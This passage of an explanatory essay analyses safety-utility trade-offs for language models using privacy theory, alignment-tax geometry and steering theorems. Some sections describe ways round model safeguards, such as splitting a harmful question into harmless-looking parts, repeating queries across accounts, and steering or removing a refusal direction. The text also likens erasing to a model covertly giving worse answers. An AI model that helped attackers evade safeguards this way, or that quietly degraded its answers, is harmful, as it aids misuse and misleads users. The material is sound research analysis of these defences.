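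The name refers to an older problem, the information bottleneck, which is to compress Y while keeping what it reveals about X. The funnel reverses this, keeping as much of Y as necessary while removing what it reveals about X. Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm starts with the unaltered data and repeatedly merges the pair of values that reduces leakage most. The best solution is difficult to find, and the algorithm can end at a worse one, so even a theoretical frontier may be known only approximately.

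They also prove that low leakage limits what an attacker can gain under any bounded measure of success. But the guarantee is weak unless the leakage is tiny. The theorem guarantees that an attacker's chance of guessing a secret rises by no more than five percentage points only if the leakage is less than a two-thousandth of a bit.

### Flip or erase?

A small example shows how much the best method depends on how we measure privacy and utility. Suppose each person has a useful bit and a private bit. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two match for 90% of people. The data holder sees only the useful bit and wants to publish a version of it. One method flips the bit with some probability, and another erases it with some probability, leaving a visible blank.

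If the data holder flips 10% of the useful bits, the published bit matches the private one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The leakage is 1 − h(0.18), or 0.320 bits. If the data holder instead erases some of the useful bits, the blanks contain no information about either the useful or the private bit, and every bit that remains is correct. Erasing a given share of the bits therefore reduces the information about each of the two by that share.

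| Method | User's information about the useful bit | User's error rate | Average leakage | Attacker's accuracy on the private bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish unaltered | 1 bit | 0% | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| Flip 10% | 0.531 bits | 10% | 0.320 bits | 82% |
| Erase 46.9% | 0.531 bits | 23.4% | 0.282 bits | 71% |
| Erase 20% | 0.8 bits | 10% | 0.425 bits | 82% |

The error rates assume that a user who finds a blank has to guess. If utility is measured by mutual information, flipping 10% is as useful as erasing 46.9%, and erasing leaks less. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) proves that no method that sees only the useful bit can do better than erasing here. If utility is measured by the error rate, flipping 10% is as useful as erasing 20%, and flipping leaks less. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang,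 Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) proves that flipping is then optimal.

Mutual information favours erasing values because the user knows which ones are missing. That knowledge helps a doctor who can order another test when a result is blank, but not somebody who has to decide about every person immediately.

The comparison also depends on how leakage is measured. At an error rate of 10%, the attacker guesses the private bit correctly 82% of the time under either method. With flipping, every guess is equally doubtful, but with erasing, the attacker is right 90% of the time about the people whose bits remain and knows who they are. An attacker who can choose victims would therefore prefer erasing. Wang and colleagues discuss a stricter measure, which counts what an attacker learns from the most revealing output instead of the average one. By that measure, erasing leaks 0.531 bits at any rate short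 of erasing everything, while flipping 10% leaks only 0.320, so flipping is better even at equal mutual information.

Erasing is like a language model refusing a request, and flipping is like the model giving a worse answer without telling the user. A chemist can look elsewhere after a refusal but may act on a subtly wrong answer. The analogy is loose, because a model's refusals depend on the request and aren't random, and a weakened answer may be incomplete rather than wrong.

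The frontier also depends on the method's inputs. Wang and colleagues show that a data holder who can also see the private bit should flip the useful bit only when the two match. Flipping it in one in nine of those cases gives the same 10% error rate and leaks 0.278 bits instead of 0.320. A proof that no method can do better therefore applies only to methods with the same inputs.

A trade-off between privacy and usefulness is not inevitable, because a data holder can sometimes publish useful information without any leakage. Whether this is possible depends on how the useful and private data are related. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that it is impossible when they are two related bits. It can be possible when the data have more possible values, and *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls such publication without leakage perfect privacy. Suppose the private data are the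 answers to a yes-or-no question, and 20% of people skip the question for reasons unrelated to their answer. By a result of Asoodeh and colleagues, the data holder can publish who skipped it, which gives users 0.722 bits per person and reveals nothing about anybody's answer.

### Leakage from a language model

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to a language model's answers. It argues that checking each answer separately can't guarantee safety, because an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones and combine the answers. Its theory therefore measures what the attacker has learned, regardless of how harmless each answer looks.

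Take a harmful question with one right answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to that answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage of impermissible knowledge is

p₁ · log₂(p₁ / p₀).

If an attacker goes from a random guess among four options to certainty, 2 bits have leaked. Going from 10% to 90% confidence in the harmful answer leaks 2.9 bits, but going from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still has little idea of the answer. If several answers would be harmful, such as different working versions of the same malware, the measure adds their terms. Unlike mutual information, it excludes growing confidence in harmless answers, so misleading an attacker doesn't count as leakage.

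Glukhov and colleagues then set a limit, ε, on the average leakage from one exchange with the model. The limit has to hold for every question anybody could ask and every set of prior beliefs the developer considers possible. This ε is an amount of information, so its values aren't comparable with those of ε in differential privacy.

One way to meet the limit is to let chance decide whether the user gets an answer. With probability t, the system passes on the model's answer, and otherwise it returns an empty one. Glukhov and colleagues adapted the idea from randomised response in surveys, but in the terms of the last example it is a form of erasing. They set

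t = ε / (worst-case leakage of the unprotected model),

or t = 1 if that leakage is already below ε. Empty answers leak nothing, so the average leakage falls by the factor t. They are also useless, so the average utility falls by the same factor. If the worst-case leakage is 2 bits and ε is 0.1, t is 0.05. The system answers one request in 20, and users keep 5% of the utility.

### Does every user have to lose 95%?

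The 5% figure applies to this mechanism, which uses the worst question to set t for all questions. A developer who knew the worst-case leakage of each question could set a separate t for each one and still meet the limit. Suppose 99% of harmless users' requests leak nothing, 0.9% leak 0.2 bits and 0.1% leak 2 bits. The system would answer these groups 100%, 50% and 5% of the time. If all requests are equally valuable, users would keep about 99.5% of the utility. Almost all of the original mechanism's loss therefore comes from answering harmless questions as rarely as the most dangerous one.

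Glukhov and colleagues also derive a bound that covers every method that meets the limit. It concerns harmless users who want to learn something, and measures utility by how much they learn. Let U be the answer that the user wants and V the answer to a harmful question. For a single exchange, the bound is

I(U; reply) ≤ ε + H(U|V) + J.

H(U|V) is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for somebody who knew the harmful answer. J is how much the attacker learns from the reply about harmless answers to the harmful question. The inequality holds for every harmful question and every attacker the developer considers, so the combination of question and attacker with the smallest total sets the limit.

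Suppose three users each start with 3 bits of uncertainty, as if choosing among eight equally likely answers. With ε = 0.1 and J = 0, invented values for H(U|V) give these limits:

| User's question | H(U&#124;V) | Most the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The metre of a poem | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Safe storage of a toxic chemical | 1 bit | 1.1 bits |
| The same question as the attacker's | 0 bits | 0.1 bits |

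The person asking about poetry loses nothing, because the harmful answer is irrelevant to the question, but a toxicologist who needs exactly what the attacker needs can learn very little. Better filters or training can't change this as long as both get the same replies. A safety-utility trade-off is therefore unavoidable for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, but the bound gives no reason to expect a loss elsewhere.

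The bound is also weaker than the results for databases. Sankar and colleagues show that a method can reach their frontier, but Glukhov and colleagues prove only that no method can exceed theirs, so the best real method may fall well short of it. J also depends on the replies, so the developer must know something about them to calculate the limit.

### Several exchanges

An attacker can ask more than one question. Glukhov and colleagues show that if each exchange meets the limit, the total leakage over k exchanges is at most

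kε + a term for the dependence between the replies.

The extra term is zero if the replies are independent of each other once the harmful answer is fixed. It matters when replies reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose one reply is a random string of digits and another is a secret code added to that string digit by digit, modulo 10. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the code, but together they reveal all of it.

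Even without this term, the total grows quickly. To keep the total for ten exchanges within 0.1 bits, the developer must set ε to 0.01 for each, which lowers t to 0.005 in the earlier example, so the system answers only one request in 200. If the developer keeps t at 0.05, an attacker who repeats a question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one real answer, and the bound on the total rises to the full 2 bits. The guarantee is therefore worth little unless the developer can limit the number of exchanges, including those from an attacker's other accounts.

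The proof also averages over all the answers that the attacker thinks possible, and leakage about the true answer can grow faster than this average. Suppose the attacker has four equally likely options, A to D, and A is the true, harmful answer. One reply rules out C and D, and another rules out B and D. By the formula for p₀ and p₁, each reply alone raises the attacker's belief in A from 25% to 50% and leaks 0.5 bits. Together they make the attacker certain of A and leak 2 bits, which is twice the sum of their separate leaks.

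The theorem still holds, because an attacker who doesn't know the truth would also expect some replies to rule out A. Averaged over all four possibilities, each reply leaks 0.25 bits and the pair leaks 0.5. But the developer wants to protect the true answer, and for that answer the two replies together can leak more than the sum of their separate leakages.

### What a developer would need to know

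To use the theory, a developer has to decide which prior beliefs attackers might have, and the result depends heavily on that choice. An attacker who starts out 90% confident in the right answer gains 0.15 bits by becoming certain. If this is the worst case, the system can answer 66% of requests at ε = 0.1. If the worst case is an attacker who starts out giving the right answer a one-in-a-thousand chance, becoming certain gains them 10 bits, and the system can answer only 1% of requests. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its inequality holds whatever the attacker already knows.

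The developer also has to find the worst case over every possible question, and testing gives only a lower bound on it. If testers find a worst case of 2 bits but another question leaks 8 bits, a system with t = 0.05 leaks 0.4 bits on that question, four times the limit.

Sankar and colleagues face a milder version of these problems. Their frontier requires a known probability distribution and independent records, and they list web searches among the sources that still need a more general theory. Requests to a language model have even less structure. Sankar and colleagues also warn that an average guarantee may not be enough when every individual needs strong protection, as in a database of people with HIV.

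Finally, the general bound assumes that the system can't tell the toxicologist from the attacker. If a service could reliably verify professional users, it could give them full answers and apply the limit only to everybody else. The bound would then no longer apply, just as the data holder who could see both bits was able to beat the frontier for one who saw only the useful bit. Verification has drawbacks, including errors, but the theory gives a reason to consider it when harmless users and attackers need the same knowledge, because better information about who is asking can then improve the trade-off in ways a better filter can't.

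### Other limits on alignment

Two other information-theoretic accounts of alignment bound quantities other than lost capability. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel that can carry only limited information about what people want, which sets a minimum error in learning human values. If 1,024 different goals are equally likely and the feedback carries at most 4 bits, a system that has to pick one will be wrong at least half the time. The proof covers a system that acts on one feedback signal, so several independent judgements about the same goal could lower this minimum.

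Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, asks how much information one agent must send a less capable one for the second to preserve the first's intentions. If the first agent can distinguish five kinds of situation and the second only two, and all are equally common, the minimum is about 1.3 bits per step. With less than that, the second agent cannot recover some of the intended actions, however well the agents design their messages.

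## Does the structure of a model set safety against capability?

The information-theoretic limits depend on what a model's answers reveal, regardless of what happens inside the model. Two other theories are about whether the way a model internally represents its traits forces a developer who increases safety to give up some capability.

### Traits as directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584 numbers per layer, so its activations are a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. The linear representation assumption is that a trait, such as readiness to refuse, corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the trait is stronger the further the activations lie in that direction.

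Researchers often estimate such a direction by subtraction. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran each of 520 harmful requests through a model twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant reply. They defined the safety direction as the average difference between the two sets of activations. If capability has a direction too, the angle between the two directions determines how much a change along one affects the other.

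### A trade-off written as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, turns this idea into a formula. Let a be the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction. A safety intervention shifts the activations by some amount in some direction. The safety gain S is the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, and the capability change C is the part along the capability direction. The whole shift can be at most B long, because many training methods limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The largest possible safety gain is then

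S = C · cos a + sin a · √(B² − C²).

The proof uses only school geometry. Any part of the shift outside the plane of the two directions affects neither trait, so the best shift lies in that plane. This shift has a component C along the capability direction and a component y perpendicular to it. The safety direction has components cos a and sin a along the same axes, so S = C · cos a + y · sin a. The limit on length requires C² + y² ≤ B², so y is at most √(B² − C²).

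Suppose B = 1 and the angle is 120 degrees. A developer who keeps capability constant (C = 0) gets a safety gain of 0.87, which is 87% of the maximum. Getting the maximum gain of 1 requires a shift straight along the safety direction, which lowers capability by 0.5. Stopping at 95% of the maximum lowers capability by 0.20.

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With a single capability at angle a to the safety direction, the tax rate is cos² a, and the share of the safety gain available without losing capability is √(1 − tax rate).

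| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability held constant | Capability change at full safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate is the same at 60 and 120 degrees because squaring the cosine removes its sign. But at 60 degrees, the full safety gain raises capability by 0.5 instead of lowering it.

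At an angle of zero, the paper's formula gives S = C, so safety and capability rise together. The paper wrongly calls the trade-off there "linear and unavoidable" and says that gains in safety bring nearly equal losses in capability. The one-to-one loss occurs at 180 degrees. (The paper's description would be correct if the angle were between capability and danger.) The paper makes the same mistake when it says that reasoning declines more than other abilities because the angle between reasoning and safety is small. By the formula, a shift towards safety reduces reasoning only if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Elsewhere the paper does recognise that a gain in capability can add to safety when the two directions are close.

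### Predicting losses before training

Young proposes that developers measure the angles before safety training to predict which abilities will suffer, with losses proportional to the tax rates. Under the formula, however, a shift straight along the safety direction changes each capability by B · cos a, so the loss is proportional to the cosine, while the tax rate is the cosine squared. Two abilities with cosines of −0.5 and −0.1 have tax rates of 0.25 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of 25, but their losses differ by a factor of only five. The sign of the cosine also shows which abilities would improve.

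Even the cosine doesn't give the loss in test points. Young defines each capability direction as the one in which a test score rises fastest, then scales it to a length of 1, which discards how fast the score rises. Scores on two tests at the same angle can therefore fall by very different amounts, so a developer would also have to measure each test's sensitivity.

The tax rate also depends on how many capabilities the developer wants to keep constant. Twenty capabilities at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of −0.1 to safety, have a tax rate of 0.01 each but 0.20 together. The free share of the safety gain is then 89%. Adding another capability to the list can raise the joint rate but never lower it.

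The paper claims that keeping a capability constant can improve the trade-off between two safety goals, but a constraint only removes options, so it can't improve the best achievable trade-off. The apparent improvement comes from the paper's measure, which divides each gain by the largest gain possible on that goal under the constraint. Suppose the two goals are at right angles, and a capability has a cosine of 0.5 to one and −0.5 to the other. Keeping the capability constant lowers the largest possible gain on each goal from 1 to 0.87, so the largest equal gain on both goals rises from 0.71 to 0.82 by the paper's measure, while the actual gain stays at 0.71. The constraint might still help a training method that was far from the best trade-off.

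### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Models appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so they can't keep all the directions at right angles. Young therefore divides the tax into two parts. One comes from overlaps that exist because the tasks themselves are related, and it stays the same at any size. The other comes from unrelated concepts that have to share a limited space. If their directions are random, the squared cosine between two of them averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For m unrelated capabilities, the expected tax rate is about

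τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ is the permanent part. Suppose one related ability has a cosine of −0.2 to safety, so τ₀ is 0.04, and there are 40 unrelated abilities. The tax rate is about 0.079 with 1,024 dimensions, 0.050 with 4,096 and 0.042 with 16,384. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to the dimensions, the second part doesn't shrink.

Young expects arithmetic and translation to have only the part of the tradeoff that shrinks with model size. Young expects chemistry and persuasive writing to have a permanent part too, because knowing how to make a compound or persuade a reader has both good and harmful uses. But random cosines are positive as often as negative, so a shift towards safety would improve about half of the unrelated abilities. The shrinking part is therefore not a net loss, even in small models.

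The proposed test is to train a family of models with more and more dimensions and estimate each task's tax rate at every size. A rate that falls towards zero indicates an accidental overlap, and one that levels off indicates a permanent one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Two meaningless random directions in d dimensions also have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so a failed measurement could look like an accidental overlap that larger models remove. To guard against this, researchers would first have to show that their directions predict safety and capability on new examples.

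### Measured angles

The closest measurements come from Zhu and colleagues, who estimated a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions to four sets of mathematics and science problems. They then calculated its cosine to the safety direction at every layer of two models, correcting for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. Young's tax rate follows from the cosine:

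| Layer of Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine | Tax rate | Free share of the safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | +0.26 | 0.07 | 96% |
| 15 | −0.07 | 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| 19 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 26 (second to last) | −0.75 | 0.56 | 66% |

A single model can thus have almost no tax at one layer and a heavy one at another. Young's formula applies to one layer at a time and gives no way to combine layers. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues consider most relevant to refusal, the average cosine is about −0.13 in both the 7-billion-parameter model and its 3-billion-parameter relative. Its magnitude shows no sign of shrinking with model size, though two sizes are too few to test the scaling claim.

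These are not exactly the angles in Young's theory. The correct solutions were reference answers and the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction may partly separate two writing styles. The safety direction may partly reflect the wording of the refusals, which was always the same.

Zhu and colleagues also trained both models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests that the larger model fulfilled rose from 13.3% to 25.3%, and its activations moved away from the safety direction in all the layers the researchers had selected, as the negative cosines would suggest. The smaller model's share roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 20.3%, but its activations moved towards safety in some of these layers and away from it in others, with an average shift near zero. Similar training didn't make Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B fulfil more harmful requests.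 Reasoning scores barely changed in the two affected models, so they became less safe without a clear gain in capability.

Much of the loss was also avoidable. When the researchers penalised movement along the safety direction during training, the larger model fulfilled only 11.3% of harmful requests. It scored 31.3% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.7% without the penalty, a difference that could easily be chance with 448 questions. For the smaller model, penalising seven layers failed because the activations still shifted in later layers. The penalty worked only after the researchers extended it to 14 layers, so an analysis of a few layers can be misleading.

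Findings about weights resemble those about activations. Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's small capability losses to safety updates that are largely orthogonal to the model's existing transformations.

### Steering in small steps

A developer can also shift the activations directly, by adding a steering vector while the model runs. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive how safety and usefulness should change with the vector's strength, r. They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If A₀ is the alignment without steering, their first theorem is

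alignment ≥ tanh(k·r + artanh A₀).

The number k measures how well the steering separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If steering raises the score of every aligned answer by at least 2kr more than that of any misaligned answer, the odds of an aligned answer grow by a factor of at least e^(2kr). Rewriting these odds as a difference in probability gives the theorem. For small r, the guaranteed gain is roughly proportional to r.

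For questions that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the scores. The noise raises the score of a wrong answer as often as it lowers it. The average of e^x and e^(−x) is about 1 + x²/2, so the first-order effects cancel and the combined weight of the wrong answers grows with the square of the strength. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the second theorem is

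P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · q · (1 + h²r²/2)].

Here h measures the size of the noise, and q, which is at most 1, measures how tight the bound is. The table gives the values of both formulas for k = 1, h = 0.5 and q = 1, with a model that initially gives aligned answers 25% of the time and correct answers 70% of the time.

| Strength r | Aligned answers (at least) | Correct answers (at most) |
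|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 69% |
| 1 | 71% | 67% |
| 2 | 95% | 61% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 44% |

The first half-unit of steering strength adds 23 points of alignment and lowers the limit on correct answers by less than one point. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds five points of alignment and lowers the limit by 17. Halving a small strength removes about half the alignment gain and three quarters of the loss. Splitting a large step into many small ones in the same direction doesn't help, because the loss depends on the total.

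The second theorem is weaker than the table suggests. It gives an upper limit on correct answers, so the true loss could be larger. The theorem therefore can't prove that small steps cause little loss, and the case for them depends on the measurements. In the paper's experiments q is at most 0.5, which puts the limit above the model's starting score. With q = 0.5 in the example, the limit falls below 70% only when r exceeds 2.8. The theorem also holds only with some probability, which is 80% if ten answers are plausible.

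### The measured curves

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which had no alignment training, towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its aligned chat version towards harmful and racist ones. In all four cases, the measured behaviour followed an S-shaped curve like the one in the first theorem, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour. Only the two curves for the unaligned model directly measure a gain in safety, because the other two show a safe model becoming unsafe.

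With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers to MMLU questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. Scores on a coding test followed the same pattern. Wolf and colleagues judge the loss of helpfulness at a strength of 2.5 "not too great". They also cite similar trends in Anthropic's experiments steering Claude 3 Sonnet.

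The theory predicted the shape of the curves better than their steepness. Wolf and colleagues fitted k to the alignment curves and got values from 0.5 to 3, but estimates from the activations were only 0.1 to 0.4. The activation measurements compared the average aligned answer with the average misaligned one, while the theorem requires every aligned answer to gain more than any misaligned one. A softer version of the theorem allows some exceptions. The measurements did not check all the answers, so the guarantee that strong enough steering defeats any attack still depends on an unverified condition.

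The main helpfulness measure compares the probabilities of options A to D, so a refusal can't lower it. A second check with full written answers gave similar results, but neither measures over-refusal.

Steering vectors meant to change behaviours other than safety can still make a model less safe. A later paper, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), suggests that much of this harm lies in a direction that researchers can remove while keeping the intended effect. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, raised the average success rate of attacks by 10.6 points. Removing a component averaged from three other behaviours from the vector reduced the increase to 4.7 points, and removing one fitted to the sycophancy vector brought the rate below the unsteered level.

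### Small changes and straight lines

Both theories describe only small changes to a model. In Young's theory, an ability at 90 degrees to safety loses nothing from a safety shift, however large the shift. Wolf and colleagues' noise argument adds the second-order loss that this linear approximation leaves out. But they assume that the change in the last layer grows in proportion to steering strength, which also holds only for small strengths.

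Safety training can move a model well beyond this range. According to Young, averaging a model's weights from before and after training should keep equal shares of the safety gain and the capability loss. The blend that Lin and colleagues recommended reduced the capability loss without hurting alignment, so the shares weren't equal in that model.

### Which direction is safety, and which is capability?

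Treating safety as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed one such direction from three models. Refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared on some standard safety tests, but in several categories unrelated to safety the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts they had refused before. Intervening on one direction can therefore miss other reasons for refusing, and an angle measured from that direction gives little information about them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a direction can detect a trait without steering it, so the angle between two detection directions may not predict what an intervention will do.

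How much a safety direction overlaps with capability depends on which tests are used to measure capability. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in 12 models. The directions from three knowledge tests were similar, but those from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, were nearly at right angles to them. A safety direction could therefore overlap heavily with the TruthfulQA directions and not at all with those from the knowledge tests.

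The choice also affects training. Sun and colleagues' method removes the part of each safety update that would affect protected abilities. They used examples of helpfulness, truthfulness or both to estimate which directions to remove, and the resulting models differed in both safety and ability. A developer who calculates a low tax rate from one set of tests has therefore shown only that making the model safer should lower its scores on those tests very little.

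## Can risk and usefulness be weighed against each other, and who should choose?

A developer who knows the whole frontier still has to choose a point on it. If risk and usefulness had a common unit, the developer could keep adding protection until the next step would reduce usefulness by more than it reduced risk. In 2008 and 2009, two pairs of computer scientists disagreed about whether the publisher of a data file can compare risk and usefulness this way.

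### An outsider's gain against a researcher's

Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, studied files that combine characteristics an outsider may know, such as age, sex and race, with a secret, such as a diagnosis. Publishers often blur the known characteristics so that several people share each combination, and leave the secrets unaltered. The argument against this practice has four steps:

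1. A publisher can always remove either the known characteristics or the secrets. An outsider who knows only somebody's age, sex and race then learns nothing about that person's secret except how common each value is in the whole file.
2. A more detailed release is worthwhile only if it helps researchers more than this simple one does.
3. It can do so only if their work depends on relationships between the known characteristics and the secrets. Otherwise, separate tables would be enough.
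4. The outsider and the researcher both gain by making more accurate predictions, so their gains are comparable.

Brickell and Shmatikov tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 45,222 records. In one experiment the secret was a person's occupation. With age, sex and race removed, an outsider's best guess was right 13.3% of the time. More detailed releases raised that figure:

| Release | Outsider's gain (percentage points) |
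|---|---|
| Unaltered file | 10.3 |
| At least 1,000 records share each combination of characteristics (k-anonymity) | 8.9 |
| Each group's mix of occupations is close to the whole file's (t-closeness, t = 0.2) | 4.0 |

Researchers gained much less from the same releases, and Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even modest privacy requires destroying almost all the data's usefulness for such predictions.

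Brickell and Shmatikov also showed that privacy and usefulness don't have to conflict, by inventing a dataset that allows both in full. For a similar medical example, suppose two illnesses are equally common among young and old patients, and a drug cures the first illness only in the young and the second only in the old. An outsider who knows a patient's age learns nothing about that patient's illness from a file of ages, illnesses and cures, but a researcher learns exactly whom the drug helps. Brickell and Shmatikov doubted that real data often have this structure.

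### Why equal knowledge need not mean equal harm

Li and Li (2009) replied in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing* that the result follows from the assumptions. If the outsider and the researcher start with the same knowledge, analyse the file in the same way and value the same facts equally, privacy loss equals utility gain by definition. Brickell and Shmatikov avoided this equality by giving the researcher extra columns, such as education and salary, that the outsider did not have. With these, the researcher could already predict about 30% of occupations correctly without anyone's age, sex or race. Even the unaltered file raised this only to about 32%, so the outsider was bound to gain more.

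This criticism doesn't apply to the experiments in which the researcher wanted to predict something other than the secret. In one of them, the researcher predicted marital status with 69.3% accuracy from a file without occupations and 69.5% from the complete file. Occupations added only 0.2 percentage points, so no method of protection could have preserved a large benefit. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that publishers should check whether researchers need the sensitive combination at all.

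Li and Li's more basic objection is to the idea that the same fact has the same value to everybody. Suppose a file shows that half the people near a small town have cancer. Insurers might refuse the residents, but the finding could also lead to the discovery and removal of a source of pollution. Now suppose the file shows that one of two particular people has cancer. The probability is again 50%, but researchers learn nothing useful and both people lose privacy. (*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* goes further and doesn't count general findings like the one about the town as breaches of confidentiality, even when they cause harm.)

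Benefits also add up across findings and people, while a publisher has to protect each person separately. When AOL published search logs, reporters identified one user, and the company withdrew the data and fired two employees. The average loss of privacy would have been a poor measure of the harm in that case. Li and Li therefore think Brickell and Shmatikov understated the danger by averaging the outsider's gains. False conclusions also matter differently, since a false belief about somebody's health can harm that person but has no value for research.

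### Choosing as investors do

Li and Li compare the publisher to an investor, who can't subtract risk from expected return but can reject any portfolio that another beats on both. They measure privacy loss from the safest release, which has no known characteristics, and utility loss from the original data. Both measures use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is

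JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.693.

The publisher finds the privacy loss by comparing the mix of secrets in each person's group with the mix in the whole file and taking the largest divergence. The publisher finds the utility loss by averaging, over large groups such as men over 40, the divergence between the true mix and the one a researcher would estimate from the release. The two losses share a unit but aren't comparable, because the privacy loss is measured for the worst-protected person and the utility loss is averaged over large groups.

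Li and Li also used the Adult dataset with occupation as the secret. Revealing someone's occupation outright gives a privacy loss of 0.488 for the most common occupation and 0.692 for the rarest. Removing all the known characteristics gives a utility loss of 0.05. Every more detailed release they tested had a utility loss below 0.04, and many were below 0.02, so all of them were more useful by this measure. For example, requiring at least 5,000 records in each group gave a privacy loss of 0.086 and a utility loss of 0.029.

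The t-closeness rule gave the best combinations, and Li and Li would probably choose one of its three strictest settings. ℓ-diversity, which limits how common any secret can be within a group, did worse. It can let an occupation held by 0.03% of people make up a third of a group, which makes that occupation over a thousand times as likely for everyone in the group. Li and Li caution that other measures might give a different picture.

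Once the publisher has the frontier, Li and Li suggest either setting a maximum acceptable risk or choosing a point based on the slope. Suppose one step along the frontier lowers privacy loss by 0.10 and raises utility loss by 0.002, and the next lowers privacy loss by 0.02 and raises utility loss by 0.010. The first step gains 50 units of privacy for each unit of utility lost, and the second gains only two. The slope shows where further privacy gains require giving up much more utility, but somebody still has to decide whether two units of privacy are worth one of utility.

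### From survey records to dangerous answers

Attackers and legitimate users of a language model also start with different knowledge. An answer about a toxin can teach a novice attacker far more than it teaches a toxicologist, so a tester who compared how much each learned could conclude that the model mainly helps attackers, even though the toxicologist may put the answer to much better use. The two can receive different information too, because a model can refuse one request and answer another, while every reader of a published file sees the same records.

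Li and Li's baselines also work well for AI safety. Risk is what attackers gain from having the model compared with having no model, and the loss of usefulness is the drop from the baseline model. But adding up utility over all users can hide large losses for a few, such as biologists or, with some models, people who write in languages other than English.

False answers fit the privacy pattern less well. Wrong instructions for a weapon usually help an attacker less than correct ones, but a false accusation against a named person is harmful because it is false.

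The largest difference concerns catastrophic misuse. Suppose a looser filter gives each of ten million users $20 of extra value a year, or $200 million in total, but also adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $100 million a year, so the looser filter seems worthwhile. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the filter no longer seems worthwhile. Current safety tests can't measure such small probabilities, so nobody knows which figure to use.

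Limiting each person's risk, as Li and Li propose for privacy, doesn't solve this problem. In the first case, if the victims could be any of eight billion people, the looser filter raises each person's yearly risk of death by about one in 800 million, which almost any individual limit would allow. The developer has to limit the probability of the attack itself, because the harm adds up over many victims just as the benefits add up over many users.

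The analogy with privacy also fails when the person harmed is neither a user of the model nor somebody whose data it contains. An investor bears the risk and receives the return, and the people in a census share in its benefits. Somebody poisoned with a model's help may have received nothing from it and agreed to nothing. Differential privacy limits how much it matters whether one person's data are in a file, but the victim would be in the same danger if the developer had removed every trace of them from the training data. (The privacy analogy does hold when a model reveals personal details that it memorised in training.)

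### A limit, a price or a public decision

A fixed risk limit is the simplest rule, and it doesn't require putting a value on harm. But a very strict limit can rule out everything useful. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything from which an individual's data "can be identified", but Abowd and Schmutte cite proofs that useful statistics always involve some loss of privacy. A limit set without regard to usefulness can also reduce it a lot for little extra protection.

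A price on risk avoids this by considering both sides. Abowd and Schmutte propose raising ε, the limit on privacy loss, until the harm from a little more privacy loss equals the benefit of the extra accuracy. Their example is a US programme that funds schools according to the number of disadvantaged children in each district. Noise protects the children but sends some money to the wrong districts. With L districts, the expected squared error in the counts is

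2L / ε².

Raising ε from 1 to 2 removes 33 times as much error as raising it from 4 to 5, so extra accuracy is worth less and less. The example has about 13,000 districts and 46 million children, and assumes that each unit of ε costs each child $1,400:

| Basis for choosing ε | ε | Typical funding error per district | Per child |
|---|---|---|---|
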